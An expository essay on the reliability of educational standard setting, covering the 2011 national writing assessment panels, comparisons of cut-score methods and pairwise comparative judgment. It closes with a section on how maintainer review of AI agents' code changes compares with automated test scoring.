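Reports on standard setting use "reliability" for several properties. One is a single panelist's consistency, meaning whether they would put the same work sample in the same level a week later. Another is agreement on single samples, or how often two panelists give the same work the same level. A third is the stability of the cut score, or how close a second panel would come to the first panel's result. A panel can do well on one of these and badly on another. For the 2011 national writing assessment, Bay and colleagues published both the panelists' tallies and the separate results of two groups in each grade, which provide evidence on the second and third properties.

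### Two groups in each grade

The panels met in St. Louis in February 2012, with 27 panelists for grade 8 and 28 for grade 12. Staff divided each panel into groups A and B, with 13 or 14 people in each. They matched the groups as closely as they could by occupation, gender, region and race, and otherwise assigned people at random. Both groups read work from the same three test forms, and each group also read work from four forms that the other group did not.

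In the first round, every panelist classified 50 samples of two essays each. Of these, 22 came from the shared forms, so all panelists for the same grade read them. Panelists reconsidered the same 50 samples in the second round and classified 50 new ones in the third. The cut scores below are the medians of the panelists' individual cut scores.

| Grade | Level | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 (final) | Students at or above the final cut score |
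|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Basic | 120 | 120 | 120 | 80% |
| 8 | Proficient | 171 | 174 | 173 | 27% |
| 8 | Advanced | 216 | 220 | 211 | 3% |
| 12 | Basic | 120 | 122 | 122 | 79% |
| 12 | Proficient | 170 | 167 | 173 | 27% |
| 12 | Advanced | 214 | 213 | 210 | 3% |

The largest move between rounds was 9 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation among students.

### Agreement on single samples

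Panelists disagreed about individual samples much more than these steady medians suggest. Bay and colleagues report the first-round tallies for the 22 shared samples. In grade 8, 6 panelists called the highest-scoring shared sample Proficient and 21 called it Advanced. The probability that two panelists chosen at random would agree about that sample is (6 × 5 + 21 × 20)/(27 × 26) = 64%. Averaged over all 22 samples, the probability of agreement is 54% for grade 8 and 55% for grade 12.

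Panelists assigning levels at random, in the same overall proportions, would have agreed about 28% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.36 for grade 8 and 0.38 for grade 12. Only 3% of grade 8 pairs and 4% of grade 12 pairs were two or more levels apart. More than two-thirds of the panel chose the same level for 8 of the 22 samples in grade 8 and 10 in grade 12. Staff presented the samples from highest to lowest score, which probably increased agreement.

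A cut score can be stable even when panelists disagree about single samples. Bay and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a tally of 18 panelists, in which 15 called the lowest-scoring sample Below Basic and 3 called it Basic. The panelists split 9 to 9 on the second sample, and on the third, 5 chose Below Basic and 13 chose Basic. If each panelist had a firm boundary between the two levels, the median boundary would be at the second sample, with nine boundaries below it and nine above.

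Two of these panelists chosen at random would agree about the second sample only 47% of the time. Agreement has to be low for work near the cut score, because the cut score is the point where the panel divides evenly. A new panel could also split 9 to 9, with different kinds of people on each side, and the cut score would stay the same. A folder containing only excellent and terrible work would produce nearly perfect agreement but would hardly help to locate the cut score.

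The 2011 exercise provides little evidence about how consistently each panelist classified samples. In the second round, the software showed panelists their earlier classifications and let them keep any they liked, so a repeated classification was not a fresh judgment. Staff could have tested consistency by hiding a few old samples among the 50 new ones in the third round. Panelists did record their confidence in each classification, and Bay and colleagues suggest checking whether each panelist's confidence is lowest near their own calculated cut score.

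In a follow-up study after the main meeting, 16 grade 8 panelists and 18 grade 12 panelists (numbers inferred from the published counts) each classified 50 samples from the 2007 writing test. Bay and colleagues compared the results with the levels those samples had under the 1998 cut scores. Single judgments matched the old levels 64% of the time in grade 8 and 66% in grade 12. When staff turned the judgments into cut scores and reclassified the same samples with them, the match rose to 78% and 84%, because combining the judgments canceled some of the panelists' individual deviations.

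Bay and colleagues call this a high level of correspondence, which seems generous. In grade 8, panelists placed work in Advanced 98 times out of 800, and the old cut scores would have done so 16 times. The comparison is also not an independent check on the new standard, because an earlier version of the study helped prompt a revision of the level descriptions before the main meeting. That version, run after the pilot, had suggested that panelists understood the levels very differently from the 1998 panel.

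### How far apart the panelists were

Bay and colleagues measured the spread of panelists' cut scores by their distance from the panel's median.

| Grade | Level | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Basic | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | Proficient | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | Advanced | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| 12 | Basic | 10 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 12 | Proficient | 14 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 12 | Advanced | 7.5 | 8.5 | 4 |

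All six figures were lower in the third round than in the first, but those for grade 8 Advanced and grade 12 Basic rose from the second round to the third. Bay and colleagues say that the third-round figures were the smallest of all, which is not true of these two.

These figures are labeled mean absolute deviations, but they are almost certainly medians. The figures for 27 panelists are all whole numbers, and those for 28 panelists are whole numbers or halves, as medians of rounded scores would be. Means would rarely fit that pattern. One small group of grade 12 panelists also has a deviation of 0 and a standard error above 2, which would be impossible if the deviation were a mean. The grade 8 figure for Basic therefore shows that about half the panelists ended within 9 points of the panel's cut score, but not how far away the others were.

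Some panelists' cut scores were far from the panel's. After the last round, seven grade 8 panelists entered cut scores they would recommend, and Bay and colleagues list the cut scores calculated for each of these panelists on a disguised scale. Converted to the national scale, the calculated cut scores for Proficient range from 135 to 194. A cut score of 135 would make about two-thirds of students Proficient, compared with 27% at the panel's cut score of 173. The panel's result was steady partly because it was a median, which gives outlying panelists little influence.

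### Comparing groups A and B

The two groups in each grade come closer to showing what a second panel would do.

| Grade | Level | Round 1, A and B | Round 2, A and B | Round 3, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Basic | 120, 122 | 121, 120 | 115, 123 |
| 8 | Proficient | 172, 171 | 171, 176 | 173, 172 |
| 8 | Advanced | 221, 216 | 221, 217 | 211, 212 |
| 12 | Basic | 119, 121 | 122, 122 | 122, 120 |
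| 12 | Proficient | 176, 163 | 174, 167 | 175, 170 |
| 12 | Advanced | 220, 212 | 218, 209 | 209, 210 |

In the last round, the two groups' cut scores were within 2 points of each other in four of six cases. The widest gap was for Basic in grade 8, where group A's cut score would put about 16% of students below Basic and group B's about 22%. The groups had been only 1 point apart on that cut score in the second round, so judging a new set of samples moved them further apart.

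With two groups, the standard error of their average is half the difference between them. For Basic in grade 8, this is (123 − 115)/2 = 4 points. Bay and colleagues then extend their 95% confidence intervals about two standard errors in each direction. For Basic in grade 12, both groups chose 122 in the second round, so the published interval runs from 122 to 122, although nobody would expect every future panel to choose exactly 122. Two groups are too few for this calculation. The correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 instead of 2, so the interval for grade 8 Basic would extend about 51 points in each direction, which is too wide to be useful.

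Across all six boundaries, the typical gap between the two groups (the root mean square) was 6.7 points in the first round and 4.0 in the third. Judging by the bootstrap standard errors of their medians, independent groups would typically have differed by 7.2 and 6.2 points. The groups were about as far apart as expected in the first round and closer than expected in the third. With only six comparisons, that closeness could be luck, but the groups had also discussed the same samples and seen the same panel medians. Bay and colleagues say that the two groups were not entirely independent.

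The technical report seems to contain another error besides the swapped standard errors for Basic and Advanced. In the comparison of groups A and B in grade 12, the second-round entry for Advanced repeats the values for Proficient, 174 and 167. The detailed results give 218 and 209, and the table above uses these values. The correct second-round standard error is therefore 4.5 points instead of 3.5. It rose from 4.0 in the first round and fell to 0.5 in the third.

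### Teachers and the public

A second panel might also include a different mix of people. These are the final cut scores by occupation.

| Panelists (grade 8, grade 12) | Basic, 8 | Proficient, 8 | Advanced, 8 | Basic, 12 | Proficient, 12 | Advanced, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers (16, 15) | 115 | 168 | 211 | 122 | 167 | 208 |
| Other educators (5, 5) | 124 | 176 | 219 | 123 | 175 | 210 |
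| General public (6, 8) | 127 | 181 | 216 | 120 | 171 | 210 |

In grade 8, members of the public set the cut score for Basic 12 points higher than teachers did, and the cut score for Proficient 13 points higher. About 32% of students would be Proficient by the teachers' cut score and about 19% by the public's. Each gap is roughly twice its standard error, so chance could explain it, though not easily. In grade 12 the gaps were at most 4 points. Bay and colleagues write that grade 12 teachers had the lowest cut scores at every level, but the public's cut score for Basic was 2 points lower than the teachers'.

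According to Bay and colleagues, these members of the public included several prize-winning authors, who may expect more of a piece of writing than most people do. The subgroups are also small, and comparing enough of them will turn up some large gaps by chance. For instance, the six grade 12 panelists from the South set Basic at 103, while those from the other regions set it between 117 and 124.

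Staff gave groups A and B a similar mix of occupations, so the agreement between them can't show how much the mix matters. Both groups were also larger than many panels. Each group sat at three tables of four or five people, and cut scores varied much more between tables than between the two groups. In grade 8, the six tables' final cut scores for Advanced ranged from 200, which would put 7% of students in that level, to 219, which would put 1.4% there.

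### What discussion does to the evidence

Before the second round, panelists saw the panel's cut scores and a chart showing where each panelist stood, identified by a secret code. They also saw the tallies and discussed the samples that had divided them most. In the illustrative tally, the 18 panelists had used all four levels for the first sample to be discussed, with 1 choosing Below Basic, 2 Basic, 12 Proficient and 3 Advanced. The aim was to help panelists understand the level descriptions the same way.

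The spread for grade 8 Advanced then fell from 12 points to 5, although 13 of the 27 panelists did not change their cut scores. Bay and colleagues treat this kind of narrowing as evidence that the process worked. It would be good evidence if panelists changed their scores because they understood the description better, but they might have done so to avoid being outliers.

Shared influences also make standard errors too small. Suppose discussion pushes panelists in the same direction, so that the errors in their cut scores have a correlation of 0.1. For the average of 27 panelists, the true variance is then

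(1 + 26 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 4

times what the usual formula gives, and the true standard error is twice as large. Even a weak shared influence therefore matters, and recruiting more panelists for the same discussion makes the understatement worse.

The first round is the best evidence of how well panelists agree when they work separately, although they had already discussed 18 essays and practiced on six work samples together. The third round is a better test of whether panelists can apply their standards to unfamiliar work, because its samples were new. Nearly every panelist's cut scores changed in that round. In grade 12, for example, all 28 panelists' cut scores for Proficient moved, half up and half down.

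### When higher-scoring work gets a lower level

A reversal occurs when panelists place a sample in a lower level than one that scored lower. In the illustrative tally, 12 of 18 panelists called the tenth sample from the bottom Proficient, but 13 called the eleventh Basic. The real panels also produced reversals. In the first round, 22 of the 27 grade 8 panelists called one sample Below Basic, but only 12 said the same of the sample ranked just below it.

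When so many panelists make the same reversal, carelessness is unlikely to be the reason. The score may be wrong, since it depends on just two essays, each marked from 1 to 6. Panelists may also value something that the scoring guide leaves out, or one essay may dominate their impression of the pair, which Bay and colleagues recommended checking for. They cite some indication, from research on the 1998 assessment, that panelists let a good essay make up for a weak one, although ACT's advisers at the time had concluded the opposite from earlier work. A reversal by only one panelist is more likely to be an inconsistency.

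The effect on the cut score depends on where the reversal occurs. If a panelist reads five samples with scores of 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 and calls only the top two Proficient, the cut score is 31, midway between the third and fourth samples. If the panelist instead calls the samples at 30 and 34 Proficient, but not the one at 32, the regression curve is flatter but the cut score barely changes, to 31.1. If the panelist calls the top two Proficient and also the weakest, at 26, that one judgment far from the boundary lowers the cut score by 3 points, to 28.0. The effect would be smaller with 50 samples.

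*A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting* (Wyse, 2009) defines bias as the difference between the cut score a panelist intends and the one the calculation produces. It treats inconsistent ratings and gaps between available scores as two causes. Wyse examined the Angoff method and a version of the bookmark method using pilot data from the 2005 national mathematics assessment. Bias could greatly change the percentage of students above a single panelist's cut score, but it mostly had little effect on the whole group's results, except at the Basic level under both methods and the Proficient level under the bookmark method. Panels therefore seem to cancel much, but not all, of their members' inconsistency.

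Wyse and colleagues added construct maps to the body-of-work method to deal with these problems. A construct map lines up information about students and test questions with positions on the score scale. A panelist could use it to see that two classifications conflict with the scores and decide whether to change them. Wyse and colleagues tried the method in two testing programs in a large Midwestern state, and compared one of these trials with an earlier exercise that had used the traditional method. They concluded that the evidence for the new version was strong.

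*Commentary on "Construct Maps as a Foundation for Standard Setting"* agrees that the maps are a powerful aid, but argues that good practice could avoid or reduce the same problems without them. If panelists follow the scores because of a map, their classifications become weaker evidence, as they do when samples are presented in score order. A genuine reversal can also reveal a badly scored essay, so an agency should keep the classifications that panelists made before they saw the map.

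### The same order at different levels of severity

Readers can rank work in nearly the same order and still disagree about how good it is. *Cross-State Comparability of Judgments of Student Writing* (Linn, Kiplinger and colleagues, 1992) reports on a four-day workshop in 1991 with readers from ten American states. Participating states supplied student papers from their own tests, and readers from three other states scored each set using their home states' usual procedures. Correlations between the states' scores were generally high. Some pairs of states agreed on the order of the papers almost as closely as readers within one state would, but their scores were at very different levels.

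A correlation between two readers' scores doesn't show whether one reader scores consistently higher than the other. If one reader gives four papers scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, but the readers never give the same paper the same score. If Proficient begins at 4, the first reader passes two papers and the second passes one.

The states in the workshop used different scoring procedures, so the gaps may come from the scoring guides as well as the readers. A standard-setting panel works from a single set of level descriptions, which should reduce these gaps. But groups A and B in 2012 also had the same training, so their similar cut scores don't show how far apart two panels would be if different people had trained them.

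The examples used to train scorers can affect scores even when the written guide stays the same. Scorers usually learn a guide with anchor papers, which illustrate work at each score. *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) reports a study in which two groups of scorers used the same guide to score the same writing samples. One group trained with anchor papers from a single grade, and the other with anchor papers from three grades. The groups' scores differed in both size and rank order. The researchers presumed, but did not directly establish, that this was due to the anchor papers and not to a general difference in severity between the groups.

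Standard-setting panels also learn from examples. Before the first round in 2012, panelists discussed 18 essays, one at each of the six scores for each of three tasks, and tried to agree on a level for each essay. These essays probably influenced how panelists understood the descriptions. An agency could test this by training two panels on different essays and having both classify the same samples.

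## Holistic, item-based and pairwise judgments compared

Panelists who judge whole work samples can put them in much the same order and still disagree about where Proficient begins. An agency could instead use an item-based method such as Angoff or bookmark. It could also have judges compare two samples at a time and say only which is better, leaving the decision about what counts as Proficient until later.

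### Different methods on the same test

In *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy*, Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011) describe a school district where one panel of educators set cut scores for a mathematics test in several ways. They adapted the case from a real exercise to protect the district's identity. The panelists made yes/no Angoff predictions for students who had barely reached each level and could revise them after seeing the results. For the contrasting-groups method, the same panelists assigned each student on their class lists to a level based on the whole school year. Staff then set the cut scores midway between the average test scores of adjacent groups.

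| | Yes/no Angoff | Contrasting groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cut score for Level 2 | 34% | 48% |
| Cut score for Level 3 | 66% | 63% |
| Cut score for Level 4 | 95% | 77% |
| Students at Level 1 | 2% | 12% |
| Students at Level 2 | 39% | 23% |
| Students at Level 3 | 51% | 23% |
| Students at Level 4 | 8% | 42% |

Half the students would change level if the district switched from the first set of cut scores to the second. About 10% would drop from Level 2 to Level 1, 6% would rise from Level 2 to Level 3, and 34% would rise from Level 3 to Level 4. At the start, the panelists had estimated that about 30% of students belonged in Level 4. The cut scores based on their predictions about questions put 8% there, and those based on their judgments of their own students put 42%.

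Both methods probably contributed to the gap. Yes/no predictions tend to make high cut scores too high and low ones too low, as in the Pennsylvania trial of analytic judgment. Contrasting groups can err the other way if teachers misplace some students. Any student wrongly placed in the top group is weaker than those who belong there, which lowers the group's average and the cut score. Similar mistakes in the bottom group raise the cut score.

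Davis-Becker and Buckendahl recommend aiming for the middle of the range for Levels 2 and 4, which would be about 41% and 86%. This works well if the two errors are about the same size, but nobody knows whether they are. The panelists may also have had a motive to set a low Angoff cut score for Level 2, the district's "proficient" level, because the results would reflect on them.

Davis-Becker and Buckendahl propose that staff judge each method against 15 criteria, such as whether the panelists were qualified and whether they could revise their judgments, and give more weight to the better-supported method. They object to fixing the weights in advance because staff can't yet know how well each exercise will go. But if staff choose the weights after seeing the cut scores, they can favor the result they prefer. An agency could reduce this risk by having someone who hasn't seen the cut scores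 assess the exercises.

American College Testing's second 1998 writing trial tests whole-work judgment more directly, because panelists read students' booklets instead of classifying students they knew. The two groups that classified booklets set initial cut scores that were closer together than those of the two groups that estimated scores task by task. This was true at Basic and Proficient, but not at Advanced.

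Neither comparison used the body-of-work method, which uses logistic regression. The two comparisons give little reason to expect whole-work judgments to produce consistently higher or lower cut scores. Contrasting groups gave a higher cut score than Angoff at one boundary and lower ones at the other two. Classifying booklets gave a lower Advanced cut score in 1998, although Loomis and colleagues note that ACT's earlier studies had consistently found the opposite.

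Different item-based methods can also produce different cut scores from the same questions. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, had six professors judge the same 250 questions by several methods. The cut score was 71.3 out of 100 with Angoff and 64.5 with bookmark, a difference of 17 questions. The Angoff cut score was also above the range the professors had said they would find acceptable as part of the Hofstee method, which was about 53 to 70.

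Ferrara, Perie and Johnson, in *Matching the Judgmental Task with Standard Setting Panelist Expertise*, cite research suggesting that bookmark cut scores may be lower than panelists intend and lower than those from other methods. The Korean result fits this, but in another comparison the bookmark cut score was higher than the Angoff one, with 41% of examinees passing instead of 56%. So even between these two methods, neither consistently gives the lower cut score.

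Ferrara and colleagues prefer a method in which panelists match the skills each question requires to a level description. If panelists match questions 1 to 4 to Basic and questions 7 to 9 to Proficient, but cannot clearly place questions 5 and 6, the cut score belongs somewhere around those two. Body-of-work panelists do something similar with student work. The method lets a panel avoid estimating probabilities without having to read whole work samples, although Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on it.

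### Why a smaller standard error is not enough

In ACT's first writing trial, the method that produced closer agreement among panelists also produced worse cut scores. One group of panelists estimated the average score that borderline students would earn on each of nine tasks. The other group used Item Score String Estimation, in which panelists wrote down the most likely whole-number score for each task. The second group agreed more closely but set a lower cut score for Basic and a higher one for Advanced. An analysis by Reckase and Bay found that the method was biased in these directions, and ACT stopped using it.

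Suppose a barely Advanced student has a 30% chance of earning 4 on a task, a 60% chance of earning 5 and a 10% chance of earning 6. The student's average is 4.8, but the most likely score is 5. Four panelists estimating the average might say 4.5, 4.7, 4.9 and 5.1, which average 4.8. If they gave the most likely score instead, all four would say 5. Over nine such tasks, their cut score would then be 1.8 points too high, even though its standard error would be zero.

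Published standard errors are also hard to compare across methods, because reviewers define them differently. For the Angoff method, Ricker defines the standard error as the standard deviation of the panelists' cut scores, without dividing by the square root of the number of panelists. By that definition, the Massachusetts mathematics panel would have a standard error of about 2 points, instead of the half a point or the 0.13 to 0.19 points that Radwan and Rogers report. An agency could conclude from the difference in formulas alone that the body of work method is more than ten times as precise as the Angoff method.

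Cut scores that are close together can still lead to different pass/fail decisions. Ricker describes a 1991 comparison of Angoff with six other procedures. All the cut scores were within one standard error of measurement of each other, but Angoff and the other content-based procedures produced more incorrect decisions than the rest. Counting incorrect decisions requires outside evidence of who should have passed.

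Standard setters seldom collect evidence that their classifications are correct. Radwan and Rogers rated the body-of-work method on ten published criteria and gave it the lowest mark, 1 out of 3, for such evidence. Ricker rated the Angoff method on the same criteria and gave it a 2. Angoff makes no provision for this evidence either, but Ricker gave it the higher mark because an agency could collect it. The difference in marks seems to reflect the reviewers' severity more than the methods.

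The comparison in which 56% and 41% of examinees passed did have an outside measure, employers' ratings. Passing correlated with those ratings at 0.88 under the bookmark cut score and 0.69 under the Angoff one. Employers' ratings have faults, but the higher correlation is better evidence for the bookmark cut score in that examination than closer agreement among panelists would be.

### Choosing the better of two

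In pairwise comparison, also called comparative judgment, a judge reads two pieces of work and chooses the better one. Many judges do this with many overlapping pairs, and staff use a statistical model to turn the choices into a scale. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each piece of work a location q. The probability that a judge chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their locations:

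P(A over B) = e^(qA − qB)/(1 + e^(qA − qB))

Taking the logarithm of the odds gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = qA − qB. This is the logistic curve from the body-of-work method, with a second piece of work in place of the cut score.

In this invented example, judges compare each pair of three essays 15 times.

| Pair | Choices | Odds | Difference in location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 for A, 5 for B | 2 | 0.69 |
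| B and C | 10 for B, 5 for C | 2 | 0.69 |
| A and C | 12 for A, 3 for C | 4 | 1.39 |

If staff set the average location to zero, A is at 0.69, B at 0 and C at −0.69. These values fit all three results exactly, so the judges did not strictly need to compare A with C.

Real choices fit the model less closely. If A had beaten C only 8 times out of 15, the best-fitting locations would be 0.27, 0 and −0.27. The model would then predict 8.5 wins for A over B, compared with the actual 10, and 9.5 wins for A over C, compared with the actual 8. Staff use such discrepancies to find judges who choose differently from the others and pieces of work on which judges disagree.

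A judge's overall severity doesn't affect these choices. If a strict judge sees every essay as 2 units worse than a typical judge does, they see A as 0.69 − 2 and B as 0 − 2, so the difference is still 0.69. If the same judge were classifying essays, their cut score would be 2 units higher. Differences in taste can change the choices, since a judge who cares mostly about spelling may prefer B to A.

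The drawback is that the essays' overall level cancels along with the judges' severity. Adding 5 to all three locations would not change any predicted choice. Three excellent essays and three dreadful ones could produce identical tables, so someone still has to decide where Proficient begins. If a panel decides that B is only just Proficient, the cut score is B's location, 0, and a new essay located at 0.3 is Proficient.

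### Placing grades on a pairwise scale

*The application of pairwise comparisons to form scaled exemplars* describes an early version of this two-stage approach for student teachers. Judges first compared the student teachers' work in pairs. They then looked at a selection of the work in order and identified the boundary between pass and fail.

In 2023, Australian researchers published an extension for several grades, called Scaled Exemplar Standard Setting. They designed it for long pieces of work, and so that judges don't have to estimate a probability of success. They tried it on stories by school students in Queensland and Western Australia, and analyzed 6,541 comparisons of 324 stories. On average, each story appeared in about 40 comparisons.

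The researchers then chose eight stories for each of three school years, aiming for clear differences in quality and roughly equal distances on the scale. They avoided stories on which judges' choices had been inconsistent. For each year, 10 or 11 teachers looked at the eight stories in order beside descriptions of grades A to E. Each teacher, working alone, chose the point on the scale that best represented each grade, and this point could be between two stories. Most of these teachers had also taken part in the comparisons.

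These are the results for Year 4. The last column shows the midpoint between each grade's median and the median of the grade below. This midpoint is not part of the method.

| Grade | Median location | Standard deviation among 11 teachers | Midpoint with the grade below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.78 | 0.67 | 5.07 |
| B | 4.37 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| C | 0.13 | 1.79 | −1.28 |
| D | −2.69 | 1.31 | −3.57 |
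| E | −4.46 | 0.92 | |

The teachers chose typical examples of each grade, not the lowest acceptable ones. Typical examples suited the researchers' main purpose, which was to guide other teachers' grading. But an agency deciding who gets a B needs to know the lowest score that earns one. It could use the midpoint between typical B and C stories, but these are more than 4 units apart, and the teachers' choices don't show that the boundary is halfway between them. Asking teachers to choose the weakest acceptable B would be more direct.

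The researchers' main finding was that the medians fell in order from A to E and most teachers' choices were close together. The order is weak evidence because teachers saw the stories already ranked and chose the grades from the top down. The spread of their choices is more informative. For grade C, a teacher one standard deviation stricter than average would choose a story that judges would prefer to the average teacher's choice about 86% of the time.

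Differences in severity canceled out in the first stage but affected the results of the second. On the scale that teachers saw, neighboring stories were 20 points apart. Across the five grades, the most lenient Year 4 teacher's choices averaged 258 and the strictest teacher's averaged 308, a difference of two and a half stories. The researchers excluded one Year 6 teacher whose choices were 68 points below the average of the others. That teacher had placed all five grades unusually close together and may have misunderstood the task. Using the median of all the teachers' choices would have avoided the decision about whether to exclude anyone.

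### How reliable the order is

The researchers measured the reliability of the order with the person separation index, which estimates the share of the variation in locations that is real rather than error. The index was 0.951 before they removed one judge whose choices fitted poorly, and 0.962 after. The locations had a standard deviation of 4.60, so an index of 0.962 implies a typical error of 4.60 × √(1 − 0.962), or about 0.9 units.

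The index is high partly because the stories were so varied. They came from several years of schooling, and most judges can tell a young child's story from a good one by a 13-year-old. If the real differences between stories were half as large and the errors stayed the same, the index would fall to about 0.86. *Comparative judgement in education research* presents it as an advantage that pairwise scales become more reliable as the work becomes more varied. But an agency setting a cut score needs to distinguish pieces of similar quality near the boundary, and a high index for the whole collection is weak evidence that the scale can do this.

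In adaptive comparative judgment, software uses the results so far to choose the next pairs, usually matching pieces that seem about equally good. This saves judges from obvious comparisons, but critics also object that it can inflate the reliability coefficient.

To see why, suppose all the essays are equally good and every choice is a coin toss. Half the essays win their first comparison by luck, and the software then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. The model places an essay that wins and then loses above one that loses and then wins, although both have one win, because the first essay's second opponent seemed stronger. First-round winners seldom meet first-round losers again, so later choices do little to correct the mistake, and the formula can treat the resulting spread as real differences in quality. The Australian judges worked through pairs that the researchers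 had generated beforehand, so this criticism does not seem to apply to their index.

A Turkish trial published in 2025 reported a reliability of 0.89 for adaptive judgments, but the resulting scores correlated at just over 0.70 with scores from conventional scoring guides. The correlations are a more independent check than the reliability figure, although the guides are imperfect too and judges may value different things when they compare whole pieces. In a Norwegian trial of the adaptive method, nine examiners compared 107 law examination papers that had already received conventional grades. Setting grade boundaries still needed a separate step. Both trials extended pairwise judgment to new material, but neither repeated the Australian procedure for placing grades.

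The best way to check pairwise judgments is to have two separate groups of judges compare the same work and see whether their scales agree. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), an analysis of 101 sets of pairwise judgments, concludes that the usual coefficient can serve as a proxy for agreement between judges, but recommends requiring at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. It also finds that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough, about a quarter of the number used in the Australian trial.

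### Cost, severity and level

Item-based judgments take the least work. An Angoff panelist setting three cut scores on nine writing tasks makes 27 estimates in a round and reads no student work, unless staff supply examples for training. In the 2011 national writing exercise, each of the 27 grade 8 panelists classified 50 samples in a round, which required 1,350 readings in total.

Pairwise comparison needs less reading than this. With ten comparisons per sample, judges can order 50 samples in 250 comparisons, or 500 readings shared among the judges. If ten more judges then each read eight samples to place the cut score, the total is 580. But scorers had already marked the national samples, so staff had an order before the panel met. Pairwise judging is more worthwhile when nobody has a scoring guide they trust, or when examinees have answered different questions and their scores can't be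 compared directly.

A strict or lenient judge can move the cut score in both item-based and holistic methods, though taking the median of the judges' cut scores limits the effect. In pairwise judging, a judge's overall severity affects only where the cut score is placed, not how the samples are ranked. This is useful mainly because it separates disagreement about the ranking from disagreement about the boundary. If judges disagree only about the boundary, an agency knows it needs a clearer level description rather than a better ranking.

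Pairwise judgments only rank work, whereas item-based and holistic judgments give a level directly. When people choose between two AI systems' answers, for example, the better one may still be inadequate. An agency can sometimes take the level from an earlier test. *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* (2022) describes a procedure in which judges compare work from an old test that has cut scores with work from a new test that has none. If work scoring 27 on the new test seems as good as work scoring 30 on the old one, a cut score of 30 on the old test becomes 27 on the new one. Any mistake in the old cut score carries over, and scoring errors in the selected work can shift the new cut score further.

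Without an earlier cut score to reuse, adding comparisons will not show where the boundary belongs. The Australian researchers used 6,541 comparisons to order the stories but only about 155 judgments, five from each teacher for each school year, to determine what the grades meant. With 11 teachers, the average location for a Year 4 C had a standard error of about 0.54 units, and only more teachers or a clearer description of the grade would have reduced that error much.

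## What whole-output review finds in AI agents' work that automatic scoring misses

Developers usually score AI agents on long tasks by running hidden tests on the finished product or measuring it against a numerical target, without asking anyone to judge the work. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a typical task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. A grading program checks that the replacement gives the same answers as the original on many kinds of network, then that it runs at least 5,000 times as fast on networks the agent has not seen. Scores can also fall on a scale instead of being pass or fail. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark in which agents spend up to 20 hours on each of 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git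 in another programming language, and get a score from 0 to 100% on each.

Tests are easy to repeat and apply the same standard to every agent, but they cover only what their author thought to check. Someone who reads the whole product can also see whether another programmer could maintain the code, whether the agent documented it, and whether the agent changed parts of the program it should have left alone. On shared software projects, experienced programmers called maintainers already make this judgment. They read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project's official code.

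### Tests and reviewers on the same work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared automatic scoring with whole-output review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from a JavaScript library and 3 from a Python testing tool. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and could not see the tests. About 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts passed all the tests that came with the human solution.

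Reviewers then checked the change from one randomly chosen attempt per task for five kinds of fault. They called a change mergeable, meaning a project could use it without substantial extra work, only if it had none of these faults. None of the 15 changes was mergeable, not even the four that had passed every test.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
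|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with a working core function but had little connection with the other four faults. Every change had at least three of the five faults. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task. METR describes these estimates as very rough, and the reviewers had not written the original solutions.

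The small sample and demanding standard weaken the finding that no change was mergeable. If half of all test-passing changes were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. METR calls the review holistic, but the reviewers made five component judgments and used a conjunctive rule, rejecting any change that failed one. Both projects are also large and mature, and many smaller ones would accept work with less thorough documentation.

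The study also doesn't establish how many human-written changes would have passed the same review, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from poor work and how much from strict reviewers.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

The same organization tried to separate the two in a larger study in March 2026. Four active maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from past repairs to open-source software and scored automatically by running tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change, though they may sometimes have guessed.

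Counts for each model imply that 265 of the 296 changes had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The failed changes, which covered 27 problems, served to check whether the tests reject good work. Maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only 1 of those problems. The 31 were not a random sample, but this result suggests that the tests err mostly by passing inadequate work.

To measure how strict the maintainers were, the researchers also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human changes about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches.

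The adjustment then works as follows. The researchers first counted every change that failed the tests as rejected, which gave a raw acceptance rate over all the attempts. The published differences imply that the five models averaged about 57.6% on the tests and 22.7% with the maintainers, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. Next, they divided each score by the score that human work gets under the same kind of grading. All the human changes pass the tests, so the test score stays the same:

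57.6%/1.00 = 57.6%

The maintainers' score rises:

22.7%/0.68 = 33.4%

The adjusted gap is 24.2 points (57.6 − 33.4), so about 11 of the original 35 points come from strictness that also affected human work.

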